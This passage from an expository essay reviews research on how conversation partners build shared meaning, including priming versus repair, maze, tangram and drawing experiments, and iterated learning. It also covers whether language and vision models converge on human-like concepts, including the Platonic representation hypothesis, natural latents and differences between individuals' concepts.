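Pickering and Garrod based their theory of interactive alignment largely on these games. The theory starts from priming, in which hearing a word or sentence structure makes a person more likely to use it soon afterwards. They assume that people use the same mental representations for speaking and for understanding, so what one person says activates representations that the listener can use to reply without having to decide to.

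They propose that this happens at every level of language. At the level of sound, people pronounce a word less fully when they repeat it, even if their partner said it first. At the level of words, partners reuse each other's names for things, as the tangram players did. For grammar, they cite an experiment by Holly Branigan and colleagues, in which people took turns describing pictures with a partner who was secretly following a script. If the partner had said "the cowboy offering the robber the banana", rather than "offering the banana to the robber", people tended to build their next sentence the same way. An example for meaning is the pairs who kept "row" to one interpretation. The highest level is the situation model, a person's mental picture of what the conversation is about, such as the maze as a network of paths.

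The levels are connected, so copying at one level encourages copying at the others. In Branigan's experiment, people copied the structure much more when they were also using the same verb. Similarly, people were more likely to say "the sheep that's red" rather than "the red sheep" after hearing "the goat that's red" than after "the book that's red", presumably because goats are more like sheep than books are. Pickering and Garrod conclude that copying words and grammar also aligns people's situation models. In The Psychologist, the theory's proponents called linguistic repetition "the principal cause" of matching situation models.

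People use repair when this fails. A listener checks whether an utterance makes sense in their own picture of the situation and, if it doesn't, repeats it as a question or rephrases it. The other person does the same with the reply, and they continue until the difficulty is gone. B could ask "You're one along, one up?" without working out how A was counting. People need to reason about what their partner knows only if this exchange also fails. For example, a listener may work out that "John" means John Smith because the speaker thinks she has never met John Brown.

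The theory's main attraction is that people would have little to keep track of when they talk. Players who copy each other need only one picture of the maze for both speaking and listening. They could in principle each keep their own picture and remember the other's, like the director with "your monk and my machine-gun", but then each would need one picture for speaking and another for listening.

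Experiments with children support the idea that people copy by default. Simon Garrod and Aileen Clark found in 1993 that seven-year-olds in the maze game kept to their partner's latest scheme when they should have tried another. Older children and adults were twice as likely to introduce a new scheme if they had not understood their partner's last description, so children may learn when to stop copying as part of learning to converse.

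### What copying cannot explain

In the maze game, the scheme partners use most at the start usually disappears. If they mostly copied each other, they should keep using it. In a typical sequence from Mills and Healey, players refer to "the piece of the maze sticking out" at the beginning, "3rd column middle square" after 15 minutes and "6,1" after 45. Shortening the first description would never produce "6,1", because the players have changed how they picture the maze. Mills and Redeker (2023) report that partners' expressions become more systematic and abstract for a wide range of things, not only mazes.

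Garrod and Anderson had already seen that players who strictly match each other can't introduce anything new, and suggested that one player often leads. In one of their games, a player switched from horizontal to vertical lines, called them "rows", and later began giving positions as "three, three". The partner followed each time, and the pair used a grid for all 54 of their remaining descriptions. Copying explains why the partner adopted the scheme, but not why the leader introduced it.

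A leader can also use corrections to keep a scheme unchanged. When a player in another pair shortened a description to "third row, at the left", the partner asked, "You mean third row from the very top on the very left?" The player went back to the longer form and kept using it. Here conversation kept a shared scheme in place, though the scheme was longer than it needed to be.

People also copy each other less in everyday conversation than the theory suggests. In *Divergence in Dialogue*, Healey, Purver and Howes (2014) analysed two collections of recorded British conversation, with 6,616 and 95,169 turns. They scored each turn from 0 to 1 for how much of its grammatical structure it shared with the other speaker's recent turns. For comparison, they created artificial conversations by pairing each person's turns with turns picked at random from elsewhere in the collection. They also adjusted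 for shared words, since turns that use the same words often share some grammar too.

After that adjustment, people shared less grammar with the turn they were answering than with a random one. The difference was 0.024 in the smaller collection and 0.011 in the larger, and it mostly disappeared for turns two or three back. Healey and colleagues explain that people need to do something with what they have just heard, such as disagree with it or make a joke of it. In one of their examples, someone says "And it's Eileen's anniversary as well today" and the reply, "Oh bugger Eileen!", repeats the name in a completely different sentence.

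These differences are small, and adjusting for shared words may have removed some of the copying that Pickering and Garrod would count, because they think shared words encourage shared grammar. Still, a strong automatic tendency to copy grammar should have left some surplus, and there was none. This is evidence against the idea that people come to picture the same situation by copying each other's grammar. It doesn't show that the speakers pictured different situations, because the study didn't measure that.

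Copying may also do little for joint performance unless people are selective about it. In *Coming to Terms* (2012), Riccardo Fusaroli and colleagues had pairs solve a perceptual task by talking it through. Partners readily adapted to each other's language, but pairs who adapted more overall did not perform better. Pairs performed better when they converged on the vocabulary the task needed.

Copying also does not seem to be wholly automatic. According to *A model of rational interlocutors*, people reuse a computer's words more when its start-up screen presents it as basic than when it presents it as advanced. They also reuse the expressions of children and non-native speakers more than those of adult native speakers. Some of this copying looks like an effort to be understood by a partner who might not know other words.

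### Fake questions in a chat window

Mills and Healey (2006), in *Clarifying spatial descriptions*, tested whether repair affects the scheme a pair settles on by inserting fake clarification questions into the pair's conversation. Pairs played twelve mazes while typing to each other in a chat that ran through a server. The server recognised descriptions of locations and occasionally responded with a question that seemed to come from the partner. Some of these questions repeated a word from the description, as in "row?", and others were simply "what?" or "sorry?". The server imitated the partner's spelling and typing speed. After the player answered, it replied "ok" and let the game continue, without showing the real partner any of the exchange.

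The server did this to 21 pairs. It sent 237 questions about locations in total, about one for every forty turns a player took. Another 12 pairs played without interference. Afterwards, no player reported noticing anything odd.

The undisturbed pairs settled on describing the maze as a grid. A fake question every forty turns kept the other pairs using mostly concrete descriptions, based on shapes and paths, through the end of the session. Their descriptions did become more abstract between the first four games and the last four, but more slowly than those of the undisturbed pairs.

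The immediate effect was much weaker. In 101 of the 142 answers that described a location, players kept to the type of description they had just used, as the priming theory would predict. Of the 41 answers that changed type, 27 became more concrete and 14 became more abstract. The general "what?" was more disruptive than a repeated word. Players took 5.3 turns on average to give another location after a "what?", compared with 3.2 after a repeated word, but the "what?" didn't lead them to different types of description.

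Mills and Healey suggest that the questions made players less confident in the conversation and therefore cautious about trying anything abstract. This fits the results. But the fake questions could not clear up a misunderstanding, because there was none. The experiment therefore shows that signs of trouble affect which scheme a pair adopts, but it does not show that genuine repair helps them build a better one. It also suggests that an AI system that asks needless questions could hold its users back.

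Their later analysis of maze chats examines real misunderstandings. In one exchange, a player says "I'm in the 4th row 5th square", the partner asks where that is, and the player answers "The end bit". The partner adopts "the end bit", and the pair talk in terms of shapes for a while. About twenty turns later, the partner tries "the top row 3rd square". By then the pair may be counting differently, even though the wording is much the same as before.

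Mills and Healey also found that players matched each other's wording more when they were having difficulty. Someone told to go to "the top of the 5th row" might answer that they can't get to "the top of the 5th line". Repeating the rest of the phrase makes the changed word stand out. Heavy copying can therefore be a sign of trouble, and a researcher who measured shared understanding by counting repeated words would misread these exchanges.

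### Signals that nobody copies

*Conceptual Alignment* (Stolk, Verhagen and Toni, 2016) describes a game in which two people can come to understand each other without words, by moving shapes on a digital board. Only one player, the communicator, can see where both shapes should end up and which way they should point. The communicator has five seconds to make this clear by moving their own shape, and then the other player tries to move their shape into position.

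Communicators usually have to invent a signal. One might pause where the partner's triangle should go, then wiggle to show its orientation. In some pairs, the number of wiggles came to mean the number of clockwise turns. In others, the communicator skipped the wiggles and moved off in the direction the triangle should point. The same movement could mean different things to different pairs, and sometimes to the same pair at different times. The partner has to work out what the movement is for but doesn't have to repeat it, so copying cannot explain how the pair succeed.

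In an experiment published in 2014, Arjen Stolk and colleagues scanned both players' brains while they played. As pairs worked out new signals, activity in one player's right temporal lobe rose and fell with activity in the other's. This happened only in pairs with a shared history of communicating, and it followed a slower rhythm than the signals.

Stolk and colleagues see this as evidence against priming. They argue that if a signal triggered its meaning automatically, activity in the two brains should synchronise around the time of the signal. They think that a pair instead builds up a temporary set of shared concepts, which the players bring to each signal and adjust as they go. The timing is evidence against a simple version of priming, but synchronised activity does not show what either player was thinking. It may also come from the expectations, effort and relief that two people share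 when they solve the same puzzles together. The finding shows that history with a particular partner matters, but it is weaker evidence that the partners' concepts match.

### How the priming theorists replied

Critics objected to the theory as soon as it appeared. Brennan and Metzing (2004) wrote that it ignored evidence that people adapt to particular partners, such as the experiments on broken conceptual pacts. Shintel and Nusbaum (2004) argued that even recognising speech sounds takes mental effort, so people are unlikely to align their language without effort. Brown-Schmidt and Tanenhaus (2004) wanted models to include what speakers and listeners commit themselves to, together and separately, which priming leaves out.

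In their response, *The interactive-alignment model* (2004), Pickering and Garrod still held that priming at many levels aligns people's mental models, and that people rarely need to model each other's minds. They said more about repair and people's decisions not to align in *Alignment as the basis for successful communication* (2006). In *Mechanisms of alignment* (2022), Gandolfi, Pickering and Garrod added shared control of the conversation, social cognition and metacognition (people's awareness of their own thinking).

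The two sides have moved closer together. The theory always included repair, so evidence that repair matters does not refute it, and most answers to the fake questions kept the same type of description, as the theory would predict. The two sides disagree about how much priming and repair each contribute. Priming explains well why partners keep the same scheme from one turn to the next, but it explains poorly how they move to a better one, which depends on somebody proposing a change and on what happens when the change causes confusion.

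### How a correction moves the boundary of a concept

These experiments don't explain what changes in a person's concept when someone corrects them. The linguist Staffan Larsson offers a formal account in *Grounding as a side-effect of grounding*. Part of the meaning of a word like "cup" or "right" is the ability to tell, by looking, whether the word applies. Larsson represents this ability as a classifier, which takes in what a person perceives and outputs yes or no. If a partner applies the word to something the listener would have excluded, and the listener accepts this use, the listener adjusts the classifier. So people change how the word connects to the world (symbol grounding) while making sure they understand each other (conversational grounding).

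Larsson's example uses a perceptron, a simple classifier that multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total is above zero. A case with invented numbers shows how it learns. Let h be a box's position across the maze, from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right. A listener counts a box as "on the right" if

w · h + b > 0,

where w is 1 and b is −0.7. The boundary is therefore at 0.7. Now the partner says that a box at 0.6 is on the right. The listener's total is 0.6 − 0.7, or −0.1, so the listener would have said no. The listener queries the description, the partner confirms it, and the listener accepts the partner's usage. The perceptron then changes both numbers:

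new w = w + η · (y − ŷ) · h

new b = b + η · (y − ŷ).

Here y is the partner's answer (1 for yes), ŷ is the listener's (0 for no), and η sets the size of the step. If η is 0.1, w becomes 1 + 0.1 × 1 × 0.6, or 1.06, and b becomes −0.7 + 0.1, or −0.6. The boundary moves to 0.6 / 1.06, or about 0.57.

| Position of box | Total before | Total after | Does the listener now call it "on the right"? |
|---|---|---|---|
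| 0.60 (the one they discussed) | −0.10 | 0.036 | Yes |
| 0.58 | −0.12 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 0.55 | −0.15 | −0.017 | No |

The listener has also changed their mind about the box at 0.58, although nobody mentioned it, because they corrected their concept instead of memorising an exception. With η at 0.05, they would have needed to hear the same correction twice before accepting the box at 0.6.

If the two had agreed about the box, y − ŷ would have been zero and nothing would have changed. Under this rule, partners who repeat each other's descriptions don't bring their boundaries any closer unless they come across a case on which they differ. Repairing such a difference can therefore bring their boundaries closer when copying alone cannot. Larsson's account shows how such learning could work, but it is not evidence that people learn this way.

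The calculation also does not depend on a conversation, since a list of labelled pictures could supply the example and the right answer it needs. But a conversation can provide a better choice of examples, because partners who are trying to get something done tend to discover the differences that get in their way. A list might contain thousands of boxes at the far right of the maze and none near 0.6.

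## Drawing without feedback: what people lose when a partner cannot respond

The players in the maze game all spoke English, so when one description failed they could try other words. Simon Garrod, Nicolas Fay and colleagues had people communicate only by drawing, and varied how much a partner could respond. *Understanding Interactive Graphical Communication* (Fay, Garrod and colleagues, 2003) described the task and a first set of results, and their main article on this work came out in 2007.

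The task resembled Pictionary. One player drew twelve items from a list of sixteen, and the other had to work out which item each drawing stood for. Many of the items were easy to confuse, such as "drama", "soap opera" and "theatre". Players could not speak or use letters in their drawings. They drew the same items in every game and swapped roles between games.

Twelve pairs stood side by side at a whiteboard, and both players could draw at any time. Another sixteen pairs had a barrier between them and exchanged only finished drawings. Twelve more people drew alone, and the experimenters told them a partner would see the drawings later. The pairs played six games, but the people drawing alone played four because they found the task slow and difficult.

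The researchers scored a drawing's complexity by squaring the total length of its outlines and dividing by the area of ink. For a thin line of fixed width, doubling the length roughly doubles the score. People who drew alone made their drawings more complex from one game to the next, while both sets of pairs made theirs simpler. The pairs at the shared whiteboard simplified most, although this difference was reliable when the analysis compared items but not when it compared pairs. The barrier did not make the pairs less successful. Overall, matchers identified 81% of the drawings in the first game and 95% in the fifth.

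Sixteen newcomers then tried to identify a sample of the drawings. They recognised 70% of those from the pairs' first game and 68% of those from the fifth. Only the drawings from the shared whiteboard had become harder for them to recognise, even though the pairs behind the barrier had removed detail from theirs. The people who drew alone had added detail, but their drawings had not become easier to recognise.

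Garrod's lecture slides, *Interaction and communication (5)*, suggest that information moves from the drawing into people's memory of what it means. The drawing can then lose detail because the partner remembers what is left out, but a stranger has no such memory.

*How to create shared symbols* (Fay, Walker and colleagues, 2018) reports that the 2007 experiments had much the same outcome. Interacting partners made simpler drawings that grew more alike, while people without a responding partner made more complex ones. Onlookers who saw drawings from games four to six identified fewer than onlookers who saw earlier ones, but still more than by guessing.

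Researchers had found a similar pattern in speech decades earlier. In 1966 Krauss and Weinheimer studied concurrent feedback, which the listener gives while the speaker is still talking, and confirmation, which tells the speaker afterwards whether the listener chose correctly. Fay and colleagues cite this experiment and a 1992 study by Hupet and Chantraine as evidence that descriptions become more complex with repetition when a partner cannot respond. Practice at describing the same figure is therefore not enough to produce the shortening seen with tangrams.

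### A partner who was only a recording

Fay and colleagues point out that these comparisons are not quite fair. People who draw alone never interpret anyone else's drawings, and onlookers never draw. Onlookers may also pay less attention, since nobody is waiting for their answer. The team therefore ran an experiment in which some people did everything a real player does, but with a partner they could not influence.

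Fifteen pairs of students drew sixteen items for each other over six games on linked computers. One pair began by drawing a dinosaur, an exhibition space and two visitors for "museum", and by the sixth game drew only the dinosaur's spine. Another thirty students each believed they had a live partner, but they saw recordings of the pairs' drawings, played back exactly as the pairs had made them. When these students drew, a message on the screen said their drawing was being sent to their partner, but nobody received it.

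For half of the thirty students, the recorded partner drew first. These students got better at identifying the drawings, but they improved only about a third as fast as the real pairs did with the same drawings (0.41 compared with 1.20, measured on the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer). The real partners probably had an advantage because they had helped to shape the drawings. A drawing in the third game might borrow from one the real partner had made in the second, a drawing that the student watching the recording never saw.

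The other half drew first. The recorded partner could not react to their drawings and often used a different sign for the same item. These students did not reliably improve at identifying drawings, and their own drawings did not reliably become simpler. Fay and colleagues suggest that the students may have found the partner uncooperative and lost the motivation to match its signs. If so, this part of the experiment measured the effects of both feeling ignored and having no interaction.

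Outsiders can still learn a good deal by watching. In *Visual resemblance and communicative context constrain the emergence of graphical conventions*, Hawkins, Sano and colleagues (2021) had pairs play a game in which one person drew an object and the other picked it out of four similar ones. They then showed the drawings to new people. Those who saw one pair's drawings in order improved by 15.8 percentage points over the session, while those who saw a mixture from many pairs improved by only 5.6. Both groups had the same amount of practice, so the difference came from following one pair's history.

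The people who followed a single pair remained less accurate than the original viewers (75% compared with 88%), but their accuracy rose by a similar amount. The original viewers could interrupt a drawing or wait for more of it, while the outsiders saw only the finished picture. The pairs' drawings also never became arbitrary, which helped the outsiders. As sketchers dropped strokes, they tended to keep the features that best distinguished the object from the others, and a stranger can often recognise those too.

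### Copying and feedback, one at a time

Unlike a recording, a real partner can respond while a drawing is in progress and can adopt the other player's sign in the next game. Fay and colleagues separated these two abilities in a second experiment with 120 students, divided into four groups of fifteen pairs.

In two groups, players had to use a different sign from their partner's for each item. If one drew a building with a flag for "parliament", the other had to draw something else, such as a speaker at a podium. In two groups, one with this rule and one without, the matcher could not draw or interrupt, and could choose an answer only after the director sent the finished drawing. The experimenters did not tell any group whether its answers were right.

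The percentages in the results table come from applying the fitted rates of improvement to a hypothetical pair that identifies 80% of the drawings in the first game.

| Could players copy each other's signs? | Could the matcher respond during a drawing? | Correct by the sixth game | Change in complexity score per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 99% | −592 |
| Yes | No | 99% | −755 |
| No | Yes | 95% | −592 |
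| No | No | 90% | −220 (could be chance) |

The two groups that could copy share one success figure because feedback made no reliable difference to their success, and the two groups with feedback share one complexity figure because copying made no reliable difference to the complexity of their drawings. Pairs who could copy but not respond simplified their drawings from game to game, but these were still more complex overall than those of pairs with feedback. Fay and colleagues conclude that copying mainly makes communication successful and feedback mainly makes it efficient.

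Pairs without feedback understood each other just as well as pairs with it, as long as they could copy. Feedback here means a response while the other person is still communicating. Even pairs who could neither give feedback nor copy improved. These results are better evidence for copying than the maze games provided.

But the experiment did not fully separate copying from feedback. Suppose Ann draws a flag for "parliament", and in the next game Ben draws a flag for it too. Ann can now tell that he understood her. This is evidence of understanding in Clark and Brennan's sense, though it comes a game later. The ban on copying removed that evidence, and it also left each pair with two signs to remember for every item instead of one. Either effect may explain some of the loss in success.

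A simpler drawing also doesn't necessarily show better understanding. *Direct and indirect linguistic measures of common ground in dialogue studies*, a review of matching tasks, makes the same point about words: researchers often take shorter descriptions as a sign of common ground, but they may only show that the pair are putting in less joint effort. In the 2018 experiment, feedback made drawings simpler but did not improve accuracy among pairs who could copy.

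Another limit of these games is that both players had the list of items in English from the start, so they had to agree on a sign for "museum" but not on what counts as a museum. The experiments therefore test how people form a shared code for concepts they largely have in common already, which is easier than forming the concepts together.

### Signs passed down a chain

Shared signs can also spread without feedback. In an iterated learning experiment, one person learns a set of signs and then produces them for the next person to learn from. The signs pass down a chain of people who never interact, and any change that makes them easier to learn or remember can accumulate.

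*Can iterated learning explain the emergence of graphical symbols?* (2012) compares drawings from a chain of this kind with drawings from the interactive Pictionary task. The drawings in the chain did not simplify as steadily or become as symbolic. People in the chain also aligned less than interacting partners in the ideas they chose to draw and in how they put the drawings together.

Chains of learners do better at making a language regular. Fay and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Smith and Wonnacott, who taught people a miniature artificial language with unpredictable variation, as if speakers chose between two plural endings at random. As the language passed from person to person, the variation gave way to regular patterns. Smith, Fehér and Ritt found in 2014 that pairs who used such a language with each other also made it regular. So this change did not require interaction,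 though interaction may speed it up, since a pair can do in one session what otherwise takes several generations of learners.

Each person in a chain has to produce something that the next can learn from scratch, while two partners can rely on what they both remember. Groups fall in between. Members of Fay's eight-person drawing groups changed partners, and the groups settled on signs that newcomers could understand and reproduce more easily than the signs of isolated pairs. More conversation with the same partner would not have had that effect.

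### When partners stop after reaching an agreement

Unlike someone who has always drawn alone, two people who agree on a name and then part can each remember the name and how the other used it. Studies that bring such pairs back after days or weeks would help show whether shared meaning needs *continual* conversation, but they are hard to find.

*The Role of Metarepresentation in the Production and Resolution of Referring Expressions* describes an experiment by Stellmann and Brennan in which speakers described tangrams to one partner for four rounds, to a second partner for four more, and then to the first partner again. With the second partner, one speaker adopted a new name for a figure, "the anchor." Back with the first partner, speakers returned to their original way of seeing the figure with little or no disruption, even though the newer name was fresher in memory. The first partner's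 presence probably helped them recall the old name. An agreement can therefore survive both an interruption and a competing agreement, at least over a few rounds.

In *What's Yours Is Mine*, participants searched for items alongside a partner who had different targets. Three days later, they recognised the partner's targets better than items that had been nobody's target. This result is about memory for a partner's goals. The pairs had not negotiated any names, so the study did not test whether such agreements survive a break.

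The longest retest comes from research on amnesia. In *Development of shared information in communication despite hippocampal amnesia*, Hengst, Tranel and colleagues studied four people with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for forming new memories. Each played the tangram game as director with someone they knew well, such as a spouse or friend, for 24 rounds over two days. Despite severe difficulty remembering events, they agreed with their partners on names such as "siesta man", for a figure that looked like someone lying against a tree, and shortened their descriptions as quickly as healthy participants did.

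According to *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*, a review that describes the study, the two groups also did not differ in what they retained after 30 minutes and after six months. One participant still retained what they had learned after two years. People can apparently keep an agreed name without clearly remembering the conversation that produced it or practicing the name every few days.

This counts against the idea that an agreement fades soon after talk about it stops. It also fits Hawkins and colleagues' model of conventions, in which pairs do not lose a convention just because time passes. But with only four patients, a real difference between the groups could easily have gone unnoticed, and we cannot tell from a finding of no difference how many of the names either group kept. The partners were also friends and relatives who presumably kept talking about other things in the meantime,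 so strangers who met once in a laboratory might remember less.

Who came up with the name also seems to matter. In a later study by Gupta Gordon and colleagues, people with the same kind of amnesia played as matchers, so their partners supplied the names. This time the matchers learned little. The review's explanation is that "siesta man" draws on what its inventor already knows and sees in the figure, whereas a name from somebody else may seem arbitrary, and people with hippocampal damage have the most trouble learning arbitrary links.

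## Object concepts that models learn without conversation

The people in these experiments arrived at shared names by talking, drawing or gesturing to one another. A model can come to group everyday objects much as people do without having talked to any of those people, although Rane and colleagues expect AI systems to need interaction too. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested two models on a task psychologists use to study how people organise objects. The participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two.

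The objects came from THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 everyday objects. There are about 1.06 billion ways to choose three of them, so the researchers used a sample of 4.7 million choices that 12,340 people had made online. They asked the same questions of ChatGPT-3.5, which got a name and a short description of each object, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which got the photographs. They didn't tell either model how people had answered.

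### From choices to dimensions

To find out what lay behind the choices, Du and colleagues used a program that gives each object a list of numbers, one for each of up to 100 properties. The numbers start out random and are never negative. To compare objects i and j, the program multiplies their numbers property by property and adds up the results, written xᵢ·xⱼ. It then predicts how likely a participant is to pick k as the odd one out:

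P(k is odd) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)].

Here is a small example with invented numbers.

| Object | Food | Red | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Banana | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fire engine | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The strawberry and banana score 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. The strawberry and fire engine score 1, and the banana and fire engine score 0. The formula gives a 72% chance that the fire engine is the odd one out and a 21% chance that the banana is. Without the "red" column, the banana's chance drops to 9%.

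The program adjusts the numbers until its predictions fit the choices as well as possible, with a penalty that pushes most of the numbers to zero. The researchers don't specify beforehand that properties such as food or redness matter. They name each property, or dimension, afterwards by looking at the objects that score highest on it.

Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model because earlier work had found 66 for people, so the models and people having the same number is not a finding. Of the models' dimensions, 31 of ChatGPT's and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. That is a modest standard, since at 0.4 one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food and technology. Only people had separate dimensions for white, red and black, and ChatGPT made some finer divisions, such as between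 wild animals and livestock.

A more direct comparison used 48 objects and every possible set of three. The researchers counted how often people and models judged each pair to be the most similar two in a set. The models' counts correlated with people's at 0.51 for Llama 3.1, which works only with text, and 0.70 for Qwen2-VL, which saw the pictures. All these models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how far current systems differ from people. But they show that substantial agreement is possible without any conversation with the people concerned.

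Developers had trained these chatbots on human ratings, which might have taught them some of these concepts. But *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) attributes a similar result to next-word prediction alone. The structure it found in language models predicted both human judgments and patterns of brain activity. These results suggest that a model doesn't need to talk to a particular user to learn such concepts, but conversation among the people who wrote the training text may have helped form them.

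But text leaves gaps in what models learn. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with those of language models. The models' ratings were close to people's on qualities such as emotion, but less so on what people see, touch or do with their bodies. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, even on touch, and linked the gain to GPT-4's training on images. If that link is right, closing the gap requires more kinds of data, but not necessarily more conversation.

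Giving models images does not completely remove the difference between their judgments and people's. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, GPT-4o's odd-one-out choices for materials agreed with people's 47% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. To judge how poor that result is, we would also need to know how often two people agree about the same materials.

### Do models converge because they model one world?

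In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) offer a general reason to expect such matches. They argue that capable models are converging on the same statistical picture of reality, whether they learn from images or text, because both kinds of data come from the same world.

Huh and colleagues count two models as matching when both represent the same things as similar. If a language model places "apple" near "orange", a vision model should place a picture of an apple near a picture of an orange. They suggest that models move towards matching because few internal representations work well for many tasks at once, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and neural networks tend towards simple solutions.

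They also give a mathematical argument for a simplified world. Certain learning methods make the similarity of two things equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information,

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))],

which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. Suppose that in 1,000 scenes, red appears in 100, orange in 100 and both in 40. Chance would put them together in 10, so their PMI is log 4, or 1.39. If captions name every colour in every scene, the words have the same PMI as the colours, and models of either will learn the same similarity.

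Real captions leave things out. If caption writers name only one colour in 30 of those 40 scenes, omitting each equally often, then "red" and "orange" each appear in 85 captions and together in 10. The PMI falls to 0.33, and the two models no longer agree. This fits one of the paper's experiments, in which more detailed captions brought language and vision models closer together. It also suggests that agreement may be limited for ideas such as freedom of speech, which a picture can hardly convey.

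To measure the match in real models, the researchers found an image's nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model, then counted how many were the same. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. That is well above the roughly 0.1 shared neighbours expected by chance among the 1,024 pairs in the standard test, but far from a complete match.

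In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some other evidence for convergence was an artefact of how researchers measured it. Many similarity scores rise when models have more internal dimensions, even if the models have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which tends to give higher scores to models with more layers.

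To correct for this, they shuffle the pairs, so that a caption about a dog might go with a photo of a bicycle, and recompute the scores. They set a threshold τ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score s to (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or to zero if s is below τ. Suppose a small pair of models scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, and a large pair scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.42. Both rescale to about 0.14, so the large pair's apparent advantage disappears.

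After this correction, measures that compare all the distances between items showed little convergence. The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure, but stayed near 0.85 for shared nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which things are close to each other, but not on how far apart things are.

Even the agreement about neighbours may depend on the size of the test. A small collection might contain only one other dog, so both models would match a dog to that one. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) gives examples from a collection of 15 million images and captions in which each model finds a better match than it could in a smaller collection, but the two models' matches differ. These examples cannot show how common this is, but they suggest that models agree more easily on broad categories than on fine distinctions.

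*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models were more alike (similarity score 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Training therefore seems to make models less alike, and much of their resemblance could come from their shared design. The paper argues that models come to represent their input in similar ways but still reason differently about it.

The best recent evidence on the other side is harder to explain by shared design. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) calculated, for each word, which change to a model's internal state most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then looked for a rotation, which preserves lengths and angles, that would map these changes from one model to another. They fitted it on 1,446 words, leaving out the objects they planned to test. They took the difference between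 "elephant" and "dog" in a model trained only on text, rotated it, and added it to a vision–language model's processing of a dog photo. The vision–language model then reported an elephant.

This worked to a large extent even with image classifiers that had never seen text. Nothing in an untrained model would link a particular internal change to elephants, so the result must reflect something the models learned. The classifiers learned their thousand categories without conversation, but people had chosen and labelled those categories, and the researchers needed pairs of matching names to fit the rotation.

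There is also a philosophical objection, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes as the "disjunction problem". The wolf classifier that relied on snow is an example. If all the wolves in a test stand in snow, a model that responds to wolves and one that responds to snow will sort the pictures identically, and a similarity score cannot show which of the two either model represents. The paper recommends examining how models use their representations in tasks, which Murphy and Brostow's experiment partly does. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation, partly because a probability distribution over events in the world is not itself a representation that models could converge to.

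### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposes a related idea called the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that very different minds will tend to summarise the world in the same ways because of how the world itself is structured. *Natural Latents* (2025) develops the idea mathematically. A latent is something a mind infers but does not observe directly. Roughly, a latent is natural if it explains all the statistical relationships between different parts of the world and can be inferred from more than one of those parts.

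The bias of a bent coin is an example. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time. Once someone knows this, seeing the first 500 tosses doesn't help them predict the next 500. If one person sees only the first 500 tosses and another sees only the next 500, each can estimate the bias to within a few percentage points, so they will reach nearly the same number without speaking.

However, they may call it different things. *Natural Latents* says that agents can in principle translate between such concepts, but must still do "the hard work" of finding out which words refer to what. Murphy and Brostow did this for the models with the names they used to fit their rotation. Conversation could help connect two concepts that formed separately, but so could a dictionary or a set of labelled pictures.

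The mathematics applies only where natural latents exist. The paper gives intuitive reasons to expect many trained systems to use them, such as limited storage, but does not prove that they will. The rotation experiment fits the hypothesis because different models formed similar structures. The poor agreement on distances fits it less well, though the hypothesis does not require every distance to match. A model trained only on text also lacks some of the observations people use to form concepts such as red.

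### Whose concept is the human one?

All these comparisons assume that people share a single concept of each object. Du and colleagues pooled the choices of thousands of people, and a model can match the pooled choices without matching each person's. Suppose 60% of people pick the banana from a set of three objects and 40% pick the fire engine. Two random people will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that always picks the banana will agree with a random person 60% of the time, which is more often than people agree with each other, but it will be wrong about the 40% who pick the fire engine.

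The study by Marti and colleagues of finches, penguins and other animals indicates how much such averages hide. Each participant judged 36 pairs against one animal or politician, and answered every question twice. A statistical program then grouped people with similar answers. The program was biased toward few groups, and it allowed for how often people contradicted themselves so that careless answers would not count as new concepts. With about 100 people per word, it found 5 to 13 groups for animals and 9 to 19 for politicians.

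To estimate how many versions the sample had missed, the team borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species. In its basic form, the estimate is

S + [(n − 1)/n] · f₁² / (2f₂),

where S is the number of groups found among n people, f₁ the number of groups with one member and f₂ the number with two. If 100 people fall into eight groups, four with one member and two with two, the estimate is 8 + 0.99 × 16/4, or about 12. Many one-person groups suggest that there are more to find.

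The chance that two randomly chosen people had the same concept ranged from about 14% to 70% for animals, and from 13% to 33% for politicians. Yet people typically expected about two thirds of others to give the same answer as them, even when hardly anyone did.

Some of these differences may come from how people compare animals rather than from their concepts. Two people can both know what a finch is but compare it with other animals differently, one by size and the other by kind. Marti and colleagues partly met this objection by asking another 1,000 people yes-or-no questions about features, and found similar numbers of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but people were divided over whether seals are graceful.

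So an AI system that learns the average concept learns one that many of its users do not have. This need not cause trouble if the concepts are compatible, as Kabbach and Herbelot suggest. But a user who expects most people to agree with her may expect the system to agree too, and see no reason to explain what she means.

### Borrowing a meaning from the community

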